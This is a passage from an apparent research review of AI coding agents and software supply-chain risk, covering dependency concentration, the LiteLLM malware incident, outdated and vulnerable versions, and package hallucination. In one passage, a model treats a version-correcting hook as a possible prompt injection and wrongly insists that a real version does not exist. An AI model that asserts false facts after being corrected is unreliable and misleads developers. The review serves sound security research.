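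Single attempts probably exaggerate the gap for coding agents, which can see error messages and try again. Of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 3,011 answers in Erlang, 2,824 did not compile. In the paper's second experiment, which allowed retries, researchers used three coding tools, running Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5, to build 17 ordinary applications with each of six combinations of frameworks. After the first prompt, they only passed error messages back to the tool. Established combinations such as React with Express worked for most applications, often within three attempts. With SolidJS and Actix, or Svelte and FastAPI, many applications took more than five attempts or never worked.

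The prompt specified which frameworks to use, so the experiment measured how well the tools worked with each combination, not which one they would have chosen. It also did not track whether poor results led developers to abandon a niche framework. The feedback loop depends on both the tools' choices and the developers' responses. Its last step, in which developers' choices shape the training data, would take years to observe.

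Models also write better code for some libraries than for others that do the same job. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared code that six models wrote for 170 libraries and found that quality scores differed by up to 84% between similar libraries. It warns that such gaps could push developers towards a narrow set of technologies. That seems plausible, but the gaps would reinforce existing concentration only if models wrote better code for libraries that were already dominant.

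Agents could also increase concentration by making it less rewarding to maintain a package. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of this effect. Maintainers give their packages away, and many benefit indirectly from the attention of users, who read the documentation, report bugs, and sometimes buy a paid product or offer a job. When an agent selects and installs a package, the person using the agent may never visit the project's website or even know that their program contains the package.

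In the model, a developer pays to write a package, finds out how good it is, and then decides whether publishing it is worth the cost of upkeep. Users choose among the published packages. A package of quality q attracts this share of them:

share = q^σ / (m × q̄^σ)

In a theoretical model, coding agents have two opposing effects. They make packages easier to build on, which encourages developers to write more of them, but they also reduce the attention maintainers get from each user. If attention is the maintainers' only reward, the loss of attention outweighs the easier development in the long run. Developers publish fewer packages, average quality falls, and users end up worse off despite the better tools.

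The formula implies that concentration would rise, although Koren and colleagues did not set out to measure it. If half the packages disappeared and the mix of quality stayed the same, each remaining package's share would double. The concentration index would also double, and the effective number of options would halve.

This outcome depends on who uses AI and how maintainers earn money. In a version of the model where only professional developers use AI and everyone else still deals with packages directly, developers publish more packages, of higher average quality. Other sources of income could also sustain maintainers, but Koren and colleagues calculate that income per user would have to stay close to its current level.

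The main example of lost attention is Tailwind CSS, a popular toolkit for styling web pages. Its downloads kept rising, but its creator reported that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%. This fits the model, but Tailwind is a single business, and other maintainers may depend less on visitors to their documentation.

So far, developers are publishing more packages. Malo and colleagues found that growth in new PyPI packages slowed to 1% a year between the release of ChatGPT and the arrival of coding agents in February 2025, then rose to 23%. On crates.io, the Rust language's package registry, growth rose from 19% to 123%. They caution that spam and changes in registry policy may have contributed.

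npm shows a similar surge. Staltz (2026), in *AI Has Taken Over Open Source*, used the database of the security company Socket to count npm packages with at least 100 weekly downloads by the month of their creation. The count rose from about 3,000 a month in mid-2025 to more than 10,000 in 2026. Staltz acknowledges that some of these packages may have inflated their downloads. The surge does not refute a model about the long run. Nor does it mean that dependencies are less concentrated, because a new package adds variety only if programs use it. Koren and colleagues count 840,419 JavaScript repositories published as npm packages, but only 392,828 projects on which another project has ever depended.

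### Signs of variety

Agents use many different packages when they work on existing projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* covered 26,760 pull requests by five agents, in four programming languages, up to November 2025. The agents' changes imported 3,988 different external packages. The paper contrasts this variety with the narrow preferences of models tested without a project.

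However, imports can be heavily concentrated even when agents use many different packages. If one package accounted for half of all imports and 1,000 others shared the rest equally, there would be 1,001 packages but only about four effective options. Concentration matters most within a category, because a test framework can't replace a PDF library. Of the Python pull requests that imported any external package, 42% imported the test framework pytest, and no other test framework was among the ten most imported packages. Many of these projects probably used pytest already, so the agents were not necessarily following a habit of their own.

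Newly added dependencies are better evidence of what agents choose. Only 1.3% of the pull requests added any, with 2,128 additions covering 1,119 different packages. In Python, agents added the requests package most often, in 24 of the 200 pull requests that added a dependency. No single package dominated, but much of the variety came from a few pull requests that created new projects. One such pull request can add dozens of different packages, but that doesn't show whether another agent with the same task would have picked the same ones.

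The 1.3% figure is probably too low. Singla and colleagues found that agents added about 24,000 packages in what appears to be the same collection of pull requests, more than ten times as many as the study behind that figure. The difference may come from how each study detected additions. The study with the lower count found new dependencies in only nine of 7,480 TypeScript and JavaScript pull requests, which seems implausibly few for languages whose developers use so many small packages.

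The projects in this study all had more than 100 stars on GitHub, and an agent's defaults have less influence in established projects than in new ones. In a new project, the agent may choose a web framework, a database library and a test framework within an hour, and later work will build on them. New projects are also becoming more common. Malo and colleagues found that the number of new public repositories on GitHub rose by 67% in a year.

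Individual developers also seem to try more libraries when they use AI. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and applied it to 80 million GitHub commits by about 200,000 developers. Comparing each developer's behaviour at different levels of AI use, they found that developers used 2.2% more new libraries and 3.5% more new combinations of libraries when AI wrote 30% of their functions. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) similarly found that developers used more programming languages after adopting Claude Code.

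Neither result establishes that AI caused the change. Developers may adopt an AI tool because they are about to start an unfamiliar kind of project. The library data also end in 2024, before coding agents were common. More importantly, each developer can use more libraries while developers as a group become more alike. If ten data analysts build their first website with an agent and all get Flask, each has learned a new library, and Flask's share of websites has grown. However, Daniotti and colleagues also report that AI use was associated with combinations of libraries that nobody had used before, which is harder to reconcile with a narrowing ecosystem.

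Studies of code similarity are weaker evidence on this question than they may seem. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre et al., 2026) compared versions of 50 long-lived projects from 2021, 2024 and 2026. The 2026 versions contained traces of coding agents. The study measured how similar pairs of functions were in meaning and in form. Similarity fell significantly after 2021 in the 25 Java projects and did not change significantly in the 25 Python projects.

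The comparison was between functions within the same project, while a monoculture consists of dependencies shared across projects. A malicious release of fpdf2 would affect two firms whose invoice programs both depend on it, even if the rest of their code were completely different. Programs with nearly identical code would not share that risk if they used different PDF libraries.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the mixed evidence. In code from Kaggle's data-science contests, style and implementation became more alike with AI, while general approaches stayed diverse. The paper's author interprets this to mean that choices stay varied when developers make them and converge on common defaults when developers leave them to the model. On that reading, programs would converge on the same libraries if developers stopped caring which ones they used.

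### What download figures can show

Researchers could use registry data to test directly whether dependencies are becoming more concentrated. Ideally, they would take a category such as PDF libraries, calculate the index for new projects before and after coding agents arrived, and compare projects that used agents with similar ones that did not. Each of the available download studies covers only part of this.

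In *Scikit-learn was downloaded 2B times in the last year*, Pedraza Jiménez and Osborne tracked downloads of 40 popular Python libraries for data science. Downloads grew by about 2.4% a month in the 16 months before Claude Code's release and by 5.4% a month in the 16 months after it. The two work with Probabl, a company with ties to scikit-learn, but they list the limitations clearly. Downloads count installations, not users, and automated systems may reinstall the same library every time somebody changes a program. The comparison also covers only popular libraries. If less popular ones grew at the same rate, every library's share stayed the same, and the faster growth did not affect concentration.

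*ADK Arena* (2026) comes closer to measuring market share because it covers a whole category, 51 frameworks for building AI agents. The top five received over 93% of the downloads, and LangChain alone received more than the next four combined. LangChain therefore had at least 46% of the downloads, and the 51 frameworks amount to fewer than four effective options. This concentration is severe, but a single snapshot cannot show whether coding agents, fashion among human developers or LangChain's early start produced it.

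Staltz found a sign that developers are leaving the choice of packages to agents. Google searches for React date pickers, the components that let website users select a date, fell by about 80% between 2024 and 2026, while downloads of the package react-datepicker rose. But Staltz did not compare react-datepicker with its rivals, so it is unclear whether its share changed.

Existing data support the claim that agents influence which packages programs use, but do not yet show that agents have made dependencies more concentrated overall.

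### What concentration does to losses

Even if dependencies become more concentrated, the expected damage need not increase. For example, 1,000 projects might each need one PDF library, and each library might have a 1% chance per year of a compromise that hits every project using it. If all the projects share one library, the expected loss is 1% of 1,000, or 10 projects a year. The expected loss is the same if they divide equally among ten libraries that are compromised independently, because each library then puts 100 projects at risk, and 10 × 1% × 100 is also 10.

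The number of libraries changes how the losses are distributed. With one library, all 1,000 projects fail together in one year out of 100, and none fail in the other 99. With ten libraries, at least one is compromised in 9.6% of years, but this usually affects only 100 projects. Two or more libraries are compromised in the same year only 0.4% of the time, and the chance that all ten are is negligible.

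The concentration index determines how widely the yearly losses vary. For N projects and a yearly chance p of compromise, the standard deviation of the loss is:

standard deviation = N × √(p × (1 − p) × H)

This gives about 99 projects for one shared library, 31 for ten with equal shares, and 94 for the shares in the GitHub Actions example. A 94% default therefore carries almost the same risk of simultaneous failure as a complete monopoly.

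Simultaneous failures can do more damage than the same number of separate ones. Firms affected by a small incident can hire outside experts or temporarily switch to another supplier, but in a large incident they compete for the same experts, and the other suppliers may be down too. An individual firm faces the same 1% risk whether failures are simultaneous or separate, so it has little reason to choose a less common library just to make the ecosystem more diverse.

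The equal expected losses depend on assuming that every library has the same 1% risk. A popular library may be safer, because more people examine it and notice a bad release quickly. Or it may be more dangerous, because compromising it reaches more victims for the same effort. The table shows how much the expected losses change when the risks differ.

| Arrangement of the 1,000 projects | Yearly risk per library | Expected loss per year | Chance of any loss in a year | Typical size of a loss |
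|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal, independent libraries | 1% | 10 projects | 9.6% | 100 projects |
| One shared library, average risk | 1% | 10 projects | 1% | 1,000 projects |
| One shared library, better watched | 0.5% | 5 projects | 0.5% | 1,000 projects |
| One shared library, more often attacked | 3% | 30 projects | 3% | 1,000 projects |

The formula also makes the doubtful assumption that libraries fail independently. Ten PDF libraries might all use the same package to handle images, or their maintainers might all use the same tool to publish releases. A compromise of that package or tool could then reach all ten. If the correlation between any two libraries' failures is ρ, the H in the formula becomes H + ρ(1 − H). For ten libraries with equal shares, a modest correlation of 0.1 raises this value from 0.10 to 0.19, so the ten libraries offer only about as much protection as five independent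 ones.

### The LiteLLM compromise

An attack in March 2026 shows how far a popular package can reach and how failures can spread between packages. LiteLLM is a Python package that lets programs use AI models from many companies. On 24 March, attackers published two malicious LiteLLM releases on PyPI. The releases searched a machine for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists more than 119,000 downloads of these releases before PyPI blocked them. A user first reported them 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and they were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes in total. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for only about 40 minutes, but it warned everyone who had installed the package over a period of more than five hours. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable because it comes with a detailed timeline.

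The number of downloads can exceed the number of victims because one automated system can install a package many times, but it does show how quickly a popular package can spread malicious code. LiteLLM normally gets 15 to 20 million installs a week, and PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of installs during the attack had no fixed version and so fetched the newest release. Some of the affected projects had never chosen LiteLLM. LiteLLM warned that the package could have arrived as a transitive dependency, for example through a framework for building AI agents.

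LiteLLM's popularity may have helped people detect the attack. PyPI received 13 reports about it. Three days later, the same attackers compromised a second package, telnyx, and its malicious releases stayed available for 3 hours and 42 minutes, more than an hour longer than LiteLLM's. Two packages are weak evidence, and even the faster response came after 119,000 downloads.

The incident is stronger evidence against the assumption that packages fail independently. The attackers got into LiteLLM through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's maintainers used when preparing releases. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traced the campaign from the compromise of Trivy on 19 March, through npm packages and tools from the security company Checkmarx, to LiteLLM and telnyx. According to PyPI, the malware in such a campaign steals publishing credentials from developers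 who install a compromised package, and the attackers use those credentials to compromise the packages that the developers maintain. Spreading projects across several packages gives less protection if one theft of credentials can lead to the next.

None of these reports links LiteLLM's popularity to coding agents' preferences or suggests that agents caused the attack. The attack would have worked equally well if people had chosen the package in every affected project.

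### When agents write their own code

One objection to the monoculture argument is that agents often write custom code instead of using a package, as Claude Code did in both of Amplifying's surveys. If an agent writes a small cache itself, no outside maintainer can lose control of it, and no malicious update can arrive.

Replacing packages with generated code can remove many outside dependencies. In *Stdlib or Third-Party?*, Ding and Stevens (2026) used language models to write 44 Python modules that need only the standard library, most of them replacements for popular packages. Together, the replacements eliminated the need for 88 transitive packages maintained by 128 PyPI accounts. About two thirds of the modules ran at least half as fast as the originals, and some ran much faster. The slower modules were mainly replacements for packages that contain fast compiled code. For instance, the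 replacement for Pillow's handling of PNG images was 7 to 45 times slower.

A developer who asks an agent for a quick replacement will probably get worse results than Ding and Stevens, who tested each replacement against the original package and guided the models through the design of the larger modules. In Commit0, an earlier benchmark they cite, models tried to rebuild Python libraries without human help. They passed around 80% of the tests for simple libraries, under 20% for medium-sized ones, and almost none for networking and cryptography. Those models are now old, but the ranking suggests that replacing a date formatter is less risky than replacing an encryption library.

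Custom code can also reintroduce a shared risk. If many developers ask the same model for a login system, it may write the same mistake into many of their programs. In the worked example, the risk would be as concentrated if 1,000 projects had the same home-made flaw as if they all used the same flawed library, although the home-made flaw would not show up in any manifest.

When a model writes the same flaw into many programs, an attacker has to find and attack each program separately, whereas an attacker who controls a package can push harmful code to every project that updates it. The repeated flaw is harder to repair, however. When a package has a flaw, its maintainers can publish a warning and a corrected version, and automated tools can notify each project's developers to update. Copies of a model's mistake have no common name or version number, so each program's owner has to discover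 the problem independently.

How often this happens is unknown. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* reports that implementations converge, which makes repeated flaws plausible, but similar code need not contain the same security mistake. Lulla and Zhang's planned experiment will not establish whether avoiding a package makes a program safer, because its main measurements do not include security flaws in custom code.

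## Outdated, vulnerable and non-existent versions

An agent that picks a suitable package and spells its name correctly can still ask for the wrong release. A stale version is one that does not resolve to the package's latest stable release. A vulnerable version has a publicly disclosed security flaw, usually listed in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. A non-existent version is one that the package's maintainers never released.

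A version can be both stale and vulnerable. Version 2.31.0 of requests, a Python library for fetching web pages, has known vulnerabilities and has been replaced by newer releases. But an old release may have no known flaw, and the newest may have one that nobody has fixed yet. The manifest entry "requests==2.31.0" is stale, but "requests>=2.31.0" is not, because it lets pip install the latest release.

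When an agent invents a version number, the result is less dangerous than when it invents a package name, because only people with publishing rights can add a release to an existing package. An attacker who had taken over the package could publish the missing version, but would reach far more victims with an ordinary update. A request for a non-existent version therefore usually just fails and the agent has to try again, whereas a vulnerable version can install without any error.

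### Why models remember old versions

A model that writes a version number from memory has no information about releases that came out after its training cutoff. Models also tend to choose versions that were already old when their training data ended, so the cutoff only partly explains why the versions they choose are outdated.

In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow. The models had no tools and were asked to note each Python library's version in a comment beside its import. The median version GPT-5.4 specified came out about 16 months before the model's training cutoff, so it was almost two years old when OpenAI released the model. Across the ten models, the median lag behind the training cutoff ranged from 9 to 31 months, although the 31-month figure relies on a cutoff date that the researchers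 got by asking the model.

Wang and colleagues attribute the lag to older releases having had more time to accumulate in documentation, tutorials and manifests. For the requests library, 75% of version notes gave 2.31.0, although the library has more than 50 releases. *LibEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models write code for successive versions of libraries, supports this explanation. Models' scores on functions that changed between versions fell by 4.8 points across releases from before the cutoff, and by another 8.3 points after it. Scores on unchanged functions stayed flat.

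The same imbalance may explain why models choose versions with known flaws. Depending on the model, 72% to 91% of the vulnerabilities that Wang and colleagues found were public before the model's training cutoff. The training data could therefore have included the warnings, but it probably included much more code that used the vulnerable versions.

Models produce non-existent version numbers by continuing a familiar pattern. Depending on the model, between 9% and 21% of the version numbers it wrote did not match a usable release on PyPI. Most of these had the right format but had never existed. For instance, several models specified version 4.8.0 of the image-processing library opencv-python, whose actual releases have four-part numbers such as 4.8.0.74.

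Wang and colleagues report that 37% to 56% of tasks, depending on the model, involved at least one vulnerable version. These figures can't be attributed to the models' memory alone, because the researchers selected only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability and, where a model gave no version, counted the latest release as its choice.

When GPT-5.4 had to write comments, it gave a version for 95% of libraries, and 46% of its tasks involved a vulnerable version. When the prompt asked for a requirements.txt file instead, it gave a version for only 6%, so nearly all the other libraries counted as the latest release. Even then, 28% of tasks involved a vulnerable version. Old versions made the problem considerably worse, but using the latest releases would not have removed it.

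Telling GPT-5.4 to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities lowered its share of affected tasks only from 46% to 44%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's share rose from 51% to 55% after the same instruction. Giving GPT-5.4 a list of suitable versions was more effective, lowering its share to 11%.

Old versions can also stop a program from running. Python 3.12 removed a module called distutils, which many older packages need during installation. On a separate set of tasks, 91% of DeepSeek V3.2's programs installed and passed an automated check of their code under Python 3.10, but only 34% did under 3.12. An agent that runs its own code would notice such a failure and could choose a newer version, but running the code would not reveal that a working version is vulnerable.

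### Agents and people in the same repositories

*Understanding Security Risks of AI Agents' Dependency Updates* (Singla, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026), a Purdue University study, looked for known vulnerabilities in 117,062 dependency changes from pull requests by agents and people. It counted a version as vulnerable only if the flaw was public before the pull request. The proposed benchmark DepDec-Bench is based on this study.

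| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Of these, known-vulnerable versions | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Vulnerable choices with a patched release available | 86.58% | 83.31% |
| Vulnerable choices that need a major upgrade to fix | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Vulnerable dependencies removed or fixed | 826 | 1,975 |
| Net effect (fixed minus introduced) | −98 | +1,316 |

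Agents chose a known-vulnerable version about once in 41 selections, and people about once in 61. A safer release usually existed in both cases. The agents' choices were harder to fix because more of them required a move to a new major version, which may force developers to change their own code. The agents may have remembered versions from old release lines, but the study did not examine why they chose them. Critical flaws made up 23% of the vulnerabilities that people introduced and 12% of those that agents introduced.

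Singla and colleagues did not match the tasks, so these differences cannot show that agents make worse decisions than people would in the same situation. A person assigned to clear security warnings will fix many vulnerabilities, while an agent adding a feature may have no reason to touch them. The researchers use the human figures only as context. They also found that the larger human pull requests were much bigger than the larger agent ones.

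The net effect is especially sensitive to this problem. Per 1,000 dependency changes, agents introduced about 17 vulnerable dependencies and fixed 16, while people introduced 10 and fixed 31. More than two thirds of the gap in net effect comes from the difference in fixes, which depends heavily on the tasks each group was given. Agents' higher rate of selecting vulnerable versions is better evidence about how they choose versions, but differences in the kind of project or task could also explain it.

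The Purdue study counted over ten times as many additions by agents as *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, probably because the two studies used different detection methods. In the Purdue study, Singla and colleagues reconstructed each manifest before and after the change and compared the two lists of packages. The other study searched the added lines for text that looked like a dependency. The other study's narrower coverage cannot be the main reason for the gap, because it included JavaScript, and npm accounted for 72% of all the changes in the Purdue study.

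In package.json, a dependency is a pair of quoted strings, like many other entries in the file, so a line-by-line search may miss it if the change does not include the "dependencies" heading. A new manifest includes the heading, and the study's few JavaScript detections, 95 additions in just nine pull requests, do look like new manifests. Neither paper explains the gap, so this is only a likely reason. The larger count could also be somewhat too high, for example if it includes the same package once for every manifest in a repository.

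### Upgrade advice from memory

Sonatype asked GPT-5, which had no live data about package versions, to recommend a better version of each direct dependency in companies' applications. Sonatype's *From Guesswork to Grounded* reports that 27.76% of the 36,870 recommendations named a version that did not exist. Sonatype sells a service that gives coding agents such live data.

GPT-5 recommended a non-existent version in 1.7% of cases where it stated high confidence, 19% where it stated medium confidence and 47% where it stated low confidence. But it stated high confidence in fewer than 4% of cases, so a developer who accepted only those recommendations would have had almost no upgrades. The method notes in Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) describe a single structured answer for each dependency. An agent that tried to install a non-existent version would at least have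 discovered that it was missing.

A guessed version number can also turn out to be real and malicious. GPT-5 recommended version 5.0.1 of the npm package color, which attackers had compromised to steal cryptocurrency. The attack happened after the model's training data ended, so GPT-5 had presumably guessed the next version number. The installation would have succeeded while the malicious release was available.

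Newer models recommended non-existent versions far less often. Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale* repeated the test on about 37,000 packages with seven models released between February 2025 and February 2026. Older models named a non-existent version in roughly a quarter of recommendations, and the best newer ones did so in about one in 16. Over the same period, the share of recommendations to keep the current version rose from about 17% to 33%.

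This caution can explain only a small part of the improvement, although Sonatype attributes the improvement to it. Among answers that named a new version, the error rate still falls from about a third for GPT-5 to about 9% for the best models.

Between 93% and 95% of recommendations to keep the current version were harmless, because that version had no known vulnerabilities. With the most cautious models, the rest left 800 to 900 critical or high-severity vulnerabilities in place. Some had no safe upgrade, but Sonatype calculates that using its data would have avoided more than half.

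More caution did not necessarily mean a worse result overall. About 5,300 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities remained after all the recommendations from Claude Sonnet 3.7, the oldest model in the test, compared with about 4,100 after those from Claude Opus 4.6. Sonatype gives much higher totals elsewhere in the same report, so these figures are better evidence of which model left fewer vulnerabilities than of how many each left.

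Sonatype's test of its own product is weaker evidence. On 397 deliberately difficult packages, the small model GPT-5 Nano invented 6.8% of versions with the company's service and 88.9% without it. Opus 4.6 invented 32.0% without the service. The comparison shows that looking versions up helps, but not that it requires this service, because public registries also list which versions exist. Sonatype's vulnerability data may add something that a registry lookup cannot, but the company did not compare the two.

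### Correcting a version before it reaches the manifest

YUL, the tool Sharma and colleagues presented in November 2026, looks up versions in the public registries for the agent. It uses a hook, a command the harness runs automatically at a fixed point, in this case before the agent changes a manifest.

Suppose an agent tries to save a requirements.txt file with the entries "numpy==1.26.4" and "pandas<3". YUL intercepts the file and looks up the latest releases of both packages on PyPI. In the paper's example, these are numpy 2.5.4 and pandas 3.0.6. The first entry names an old release and the second excludes the newest, so YUL blocks the write. It sends the model the newer numpy version and suggests the range ">=3.0.6,<4.0.0" for pandas. The agent then tries again, and YUL checks the new file. YUL also checks install commands that specify a version, but allows commands without one because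 the package manager will fetch the latest release.

Sharma and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the harness OpenCode on their 60 tasks, ten from each of six ecosystems. They ran the tasks three times with YUL and three times without. The table shows how often the agents declared a stale version in the runs without YUL, excluding runs in which they did not declare the package the task was built around.

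| Ecosystem | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

The overall rates depend heavily on GitHub Actions and fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek when it is excluded. The npm result is based on very few runs.

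A project that uses GitHub Actions describes each automated job, such as testing or releasing the software, in a workflow file. *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) explains that a line beginning with "uses:" in this file calls a reusable component known as an action. No install command looks up the action's latest version and writes this line, and both agents wrote it from memory. For example, they requested version 4 of the action that fetches a project's code when the latest release was 7.0.1.

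For Python and JavaScript, the agents usually ran commands such as "uv add" or "npm install", which look up the latest release and record it. In a few Python runs they wrote an open-ended range by hand, which also allowed the latest release. Either way, they did not need to remember the right version. Maven falls in between. Opus checked the central Java registry before writing the manifest in 24 of 30 runs, while DeepSeek did so in only 14, which probably explains much of the difference between them.

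Looking up a version did not always help. DeepSeek twice used a search service whose index was out of date. In another run, it found the latest release of a database connector, the first under a new numbering scheme, but chose an older release "for predictability".

A stale action can still be secure, because the label "v4" is a movable tag that the action's maintainers can point to newer releases within version 4. However, an attacker who gains control of the action can move the tag too. In 2025, attackers did this to the action tj-actions/changed-files to steal secrets from projects. GitHub therefore recommends identifying an action by its commit hash, a fingerprint of one exact state of the code, according to *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026). *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions* (2025) found tags in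 93.7% of 382 workflows and commit hashes in only 6.3%, so the agents may have learned to use tags from people's workflows.

With YUL installed, the agents first wrote a stale version in 42 Opus runs and 54 DeepSeek runs, then switched to the latest release in 39 (93%) and 52 (96%) of those runs, respectively. For GitHub Actions, YUL suggested the commit hash of the latest release. A hash protects the project if someone moves a tag, but it also keeps later fixes out until somebody updates the hash.

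Two of the three Opus failures occurred because YUL could not read an unusual section of a Rust manifest. Both DeepSeek failures occurred because the model treated the correction as untrustworthy. It described the correction as a possible prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads, and in one run it still claimed that version 7 did not exist. OpenCode had returned YUL's message as a tool error without identifying its source. Claude Code's system prompt contains an instruction to treat messages from hooks as coming from the user, and Opus never described the correction as a possible injection.

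The remaining Opus failure was a deliberate choice of an old version. In one task, the project had to run on Java 7, and both agents usually chose an old release of the programming language Kotlin because newer ones no longer supported Java 7. In another, they chose an older release of a Go package because later releases needed a newer version of Go than the machine had. These versions count as stale, but they may well be the right ones.

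Sharma and colleagues counted a run as corrected if it ended on the latest release, whether or not the program then met its compatibility requirements. Some of the corrections may therefore have replaced a version the agent had chosen for good reason. The check also covers only what the manifest declares. Even if the declared range permits the latest release, an older one may be installed, for example because of a lockfile.

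YUL checks whether a release is the latest, not whether it is safe. Its latest-release rule conflicts with cooldowns, which block releases until they have been public for a set time. During the LiteLLM attack, such a rule would have directed agents to the malicious release until PyPI blocked it.

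## What counts as a hallucinated package, and how often it happens

A package hallucination is a model's reference to a package that did not exist in the registry when the model generated the text. A made-up version of a real package is a different error. Researchers applying this definition have to decide which words in an answer are package names, which registry to search, and what that registry contained at the time. They have made these decisions differently, which can change the measured hallucination rate by several percentage points.

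### Hard cases

Import names cause the most trouble because they can differ from package names. A program that uses Pillow imports it as PIL, so a researcher who looks up every imported name on PyPI may count correct code as a hallucination. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), a study of newer models, therefore excludes a Python name that appears only in import statements if a public list maps it to an existing package. The name still counts as a suspected hallucination if a model also writes it in an install command, because pip fetches whatever is registered under that exact name.

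Python also comes with a standard library, modules such as os and json that programs can import without installing anything. These modules are not on PyPI, but they exist, so they are not hallucinations. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, asked eight small open models to list useful packages. Counting standard-library modules as invented raised the models' combined Python hallucination rate from 24.7% to 32.3%. The gap grew to 9.4 percentage points when the models had to revise their own answers, and the paper concludes that earlier work overstated Python rates by up to that much.

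That conclusion is based only on the lists these eight models wrote. It cannot apply to GPT-4 Turbo, the best model of 2024, because its entire Python hallucination rate was 3.59%. Churilov found no standard-library modules among the suspected hallucinations, so the size of this error seems to depend on how a study collects names.

A package name that a model invented is still a hallucination if somebody registers it later, even though a search today would find the package. Churilov therefore compared each package's creation date with when the model answered.

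*Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule that also counts any package registered after the model's training cutoff, because the model could not have learned about it and must have guessed the name. This makes sense for a model that answers from memory, but a coding agent can find a new package by searching the registry, and the rule would count that correct choice as a hallucination.

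One advantage of the stricter rule is that it counts invented names that an attacker has already registered when the model writes them. An ordinary registry check misses this case, the most dangerous one, because the package exists. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), the first large study of the problem, describes its rates as a lower bound for this reason.

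Malicious packages that a registry has removed are harder to classify. npm can replace such a package with a harmless placeholder. The name then still exists, so a reference to it is not a hallucination. On PyPI, a removed package leaves no creation date, so Churilov classes these names as unknown rather than as hallucinations. Strictly, a reference is a hallucination if PyPI had already removed the package when the model answered, even if the model had learned a name that was once real. Removed packages of any kind seem to have little effect on the overall rate, since Spracklen and colleagues found only 133 among 76,489 invented Python names.

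A real package with the wrong purpose is not a hallucination. The outdated fpdf in the invoice example already has an owner, so an outsider cannot claim the name. *PackMonitor* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes packages from the wrong ecosystem. The two definitions mostly agree, because a package that exists only on npm does not exist on PyPI, so a pip command that names it is a hallucination under both. About 9% of the invented Python names in the study by Spracklen and colleagues were real npm packages.

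A model may also write a name that the registry's rules forbid, such as one with a space. No such package exists, so the name fits the definition, but nobody can register and exploit it. Churilov leaves these names out.

Other invented names are valid, but only one account or organisation can register them. In one of Churilov's examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote code that loads @opentelemetry/auto, which does not exist. The part before the slash is an npm scope, a prefix under which only its owner can publish packages. Churilov counts this name as a hallucination, so a hallucination rate is higher than the share of names that an attacker could use.

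### Where "one in five" comes from

Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models, the newest released around the beginning of 2024. Three were commercial (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo), and 13 were open models such as CodeLlama, DeepSeek Coder and Mistral. Half of the prompts were questions from Stack Overflow. For the other half, the researchers had Llama 2 turn descriptions of popular packages into coding tasks. Each model wrote 19,200 code samples per language. Fourteen models wrote in both Python and JavaScript and two in Python only, for a total of 576,000 samples.

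The researchers took package names from install commands rather than import statements, because import names are unreliable. Install commands appeared in only about 7% of the output, so the researchers also asked each model which packages its code needed and, separately, which packages would be useful for the original task. They then compared the names with complete lists of the packages on PyPI and npm from 10 January 2024.

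Of 2.23 million package references, 440,445 (19.7%) were hallucinations. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones.

The widely repeated claim that one in five packages suggested by AI does not exist is the overall figure for these 16 models. It mostly reflects the 13 open models, and a sample with more commercial models would have produced a lower figure. IT Brew's *why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025) gave "more than one-fifth" as the rate for open models specifically. Even in 2024, the claim was wrong for the GPT models, whose rates ranged from 3.6% to 5.8% in Python and from 4.0% to 8.7% in JavaScript.

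A model's size probably matters more than whether it is open. Most of the open models in the study were small, with between 1 and 34 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). In newer research, Djire and colleagues tested eight open models with at most 8 billion parameters and still found that 16% to 48% of the packages the models listed did not exist. In the three model families they tested at two sizes, the larger model's rate was 18 to 20 percentage points lower. Someone who runs a small model on a laptop may therefore still see a rate of 20% or higher.

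Krishna and colleagues reported an even wider range, from 0.22% to 46.15%, for 11 models of the 2024 generation in Python, JavaScript and Rust. These are percentages of answers with at least one hallucinated package, so they are not comparable with the 19.7%, which is a share of package references. The test was also small. Each model gave 455 answers per language (13 tasks, each phrased seven ways and repeated five times), so the lowest rate, 0.22%, represents a single answer. Many of the tasks involved obscure products, such as a 1970s graphics terminal, so the results reflect unusual requests more than everyday ones.

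### The same prompts on newer models

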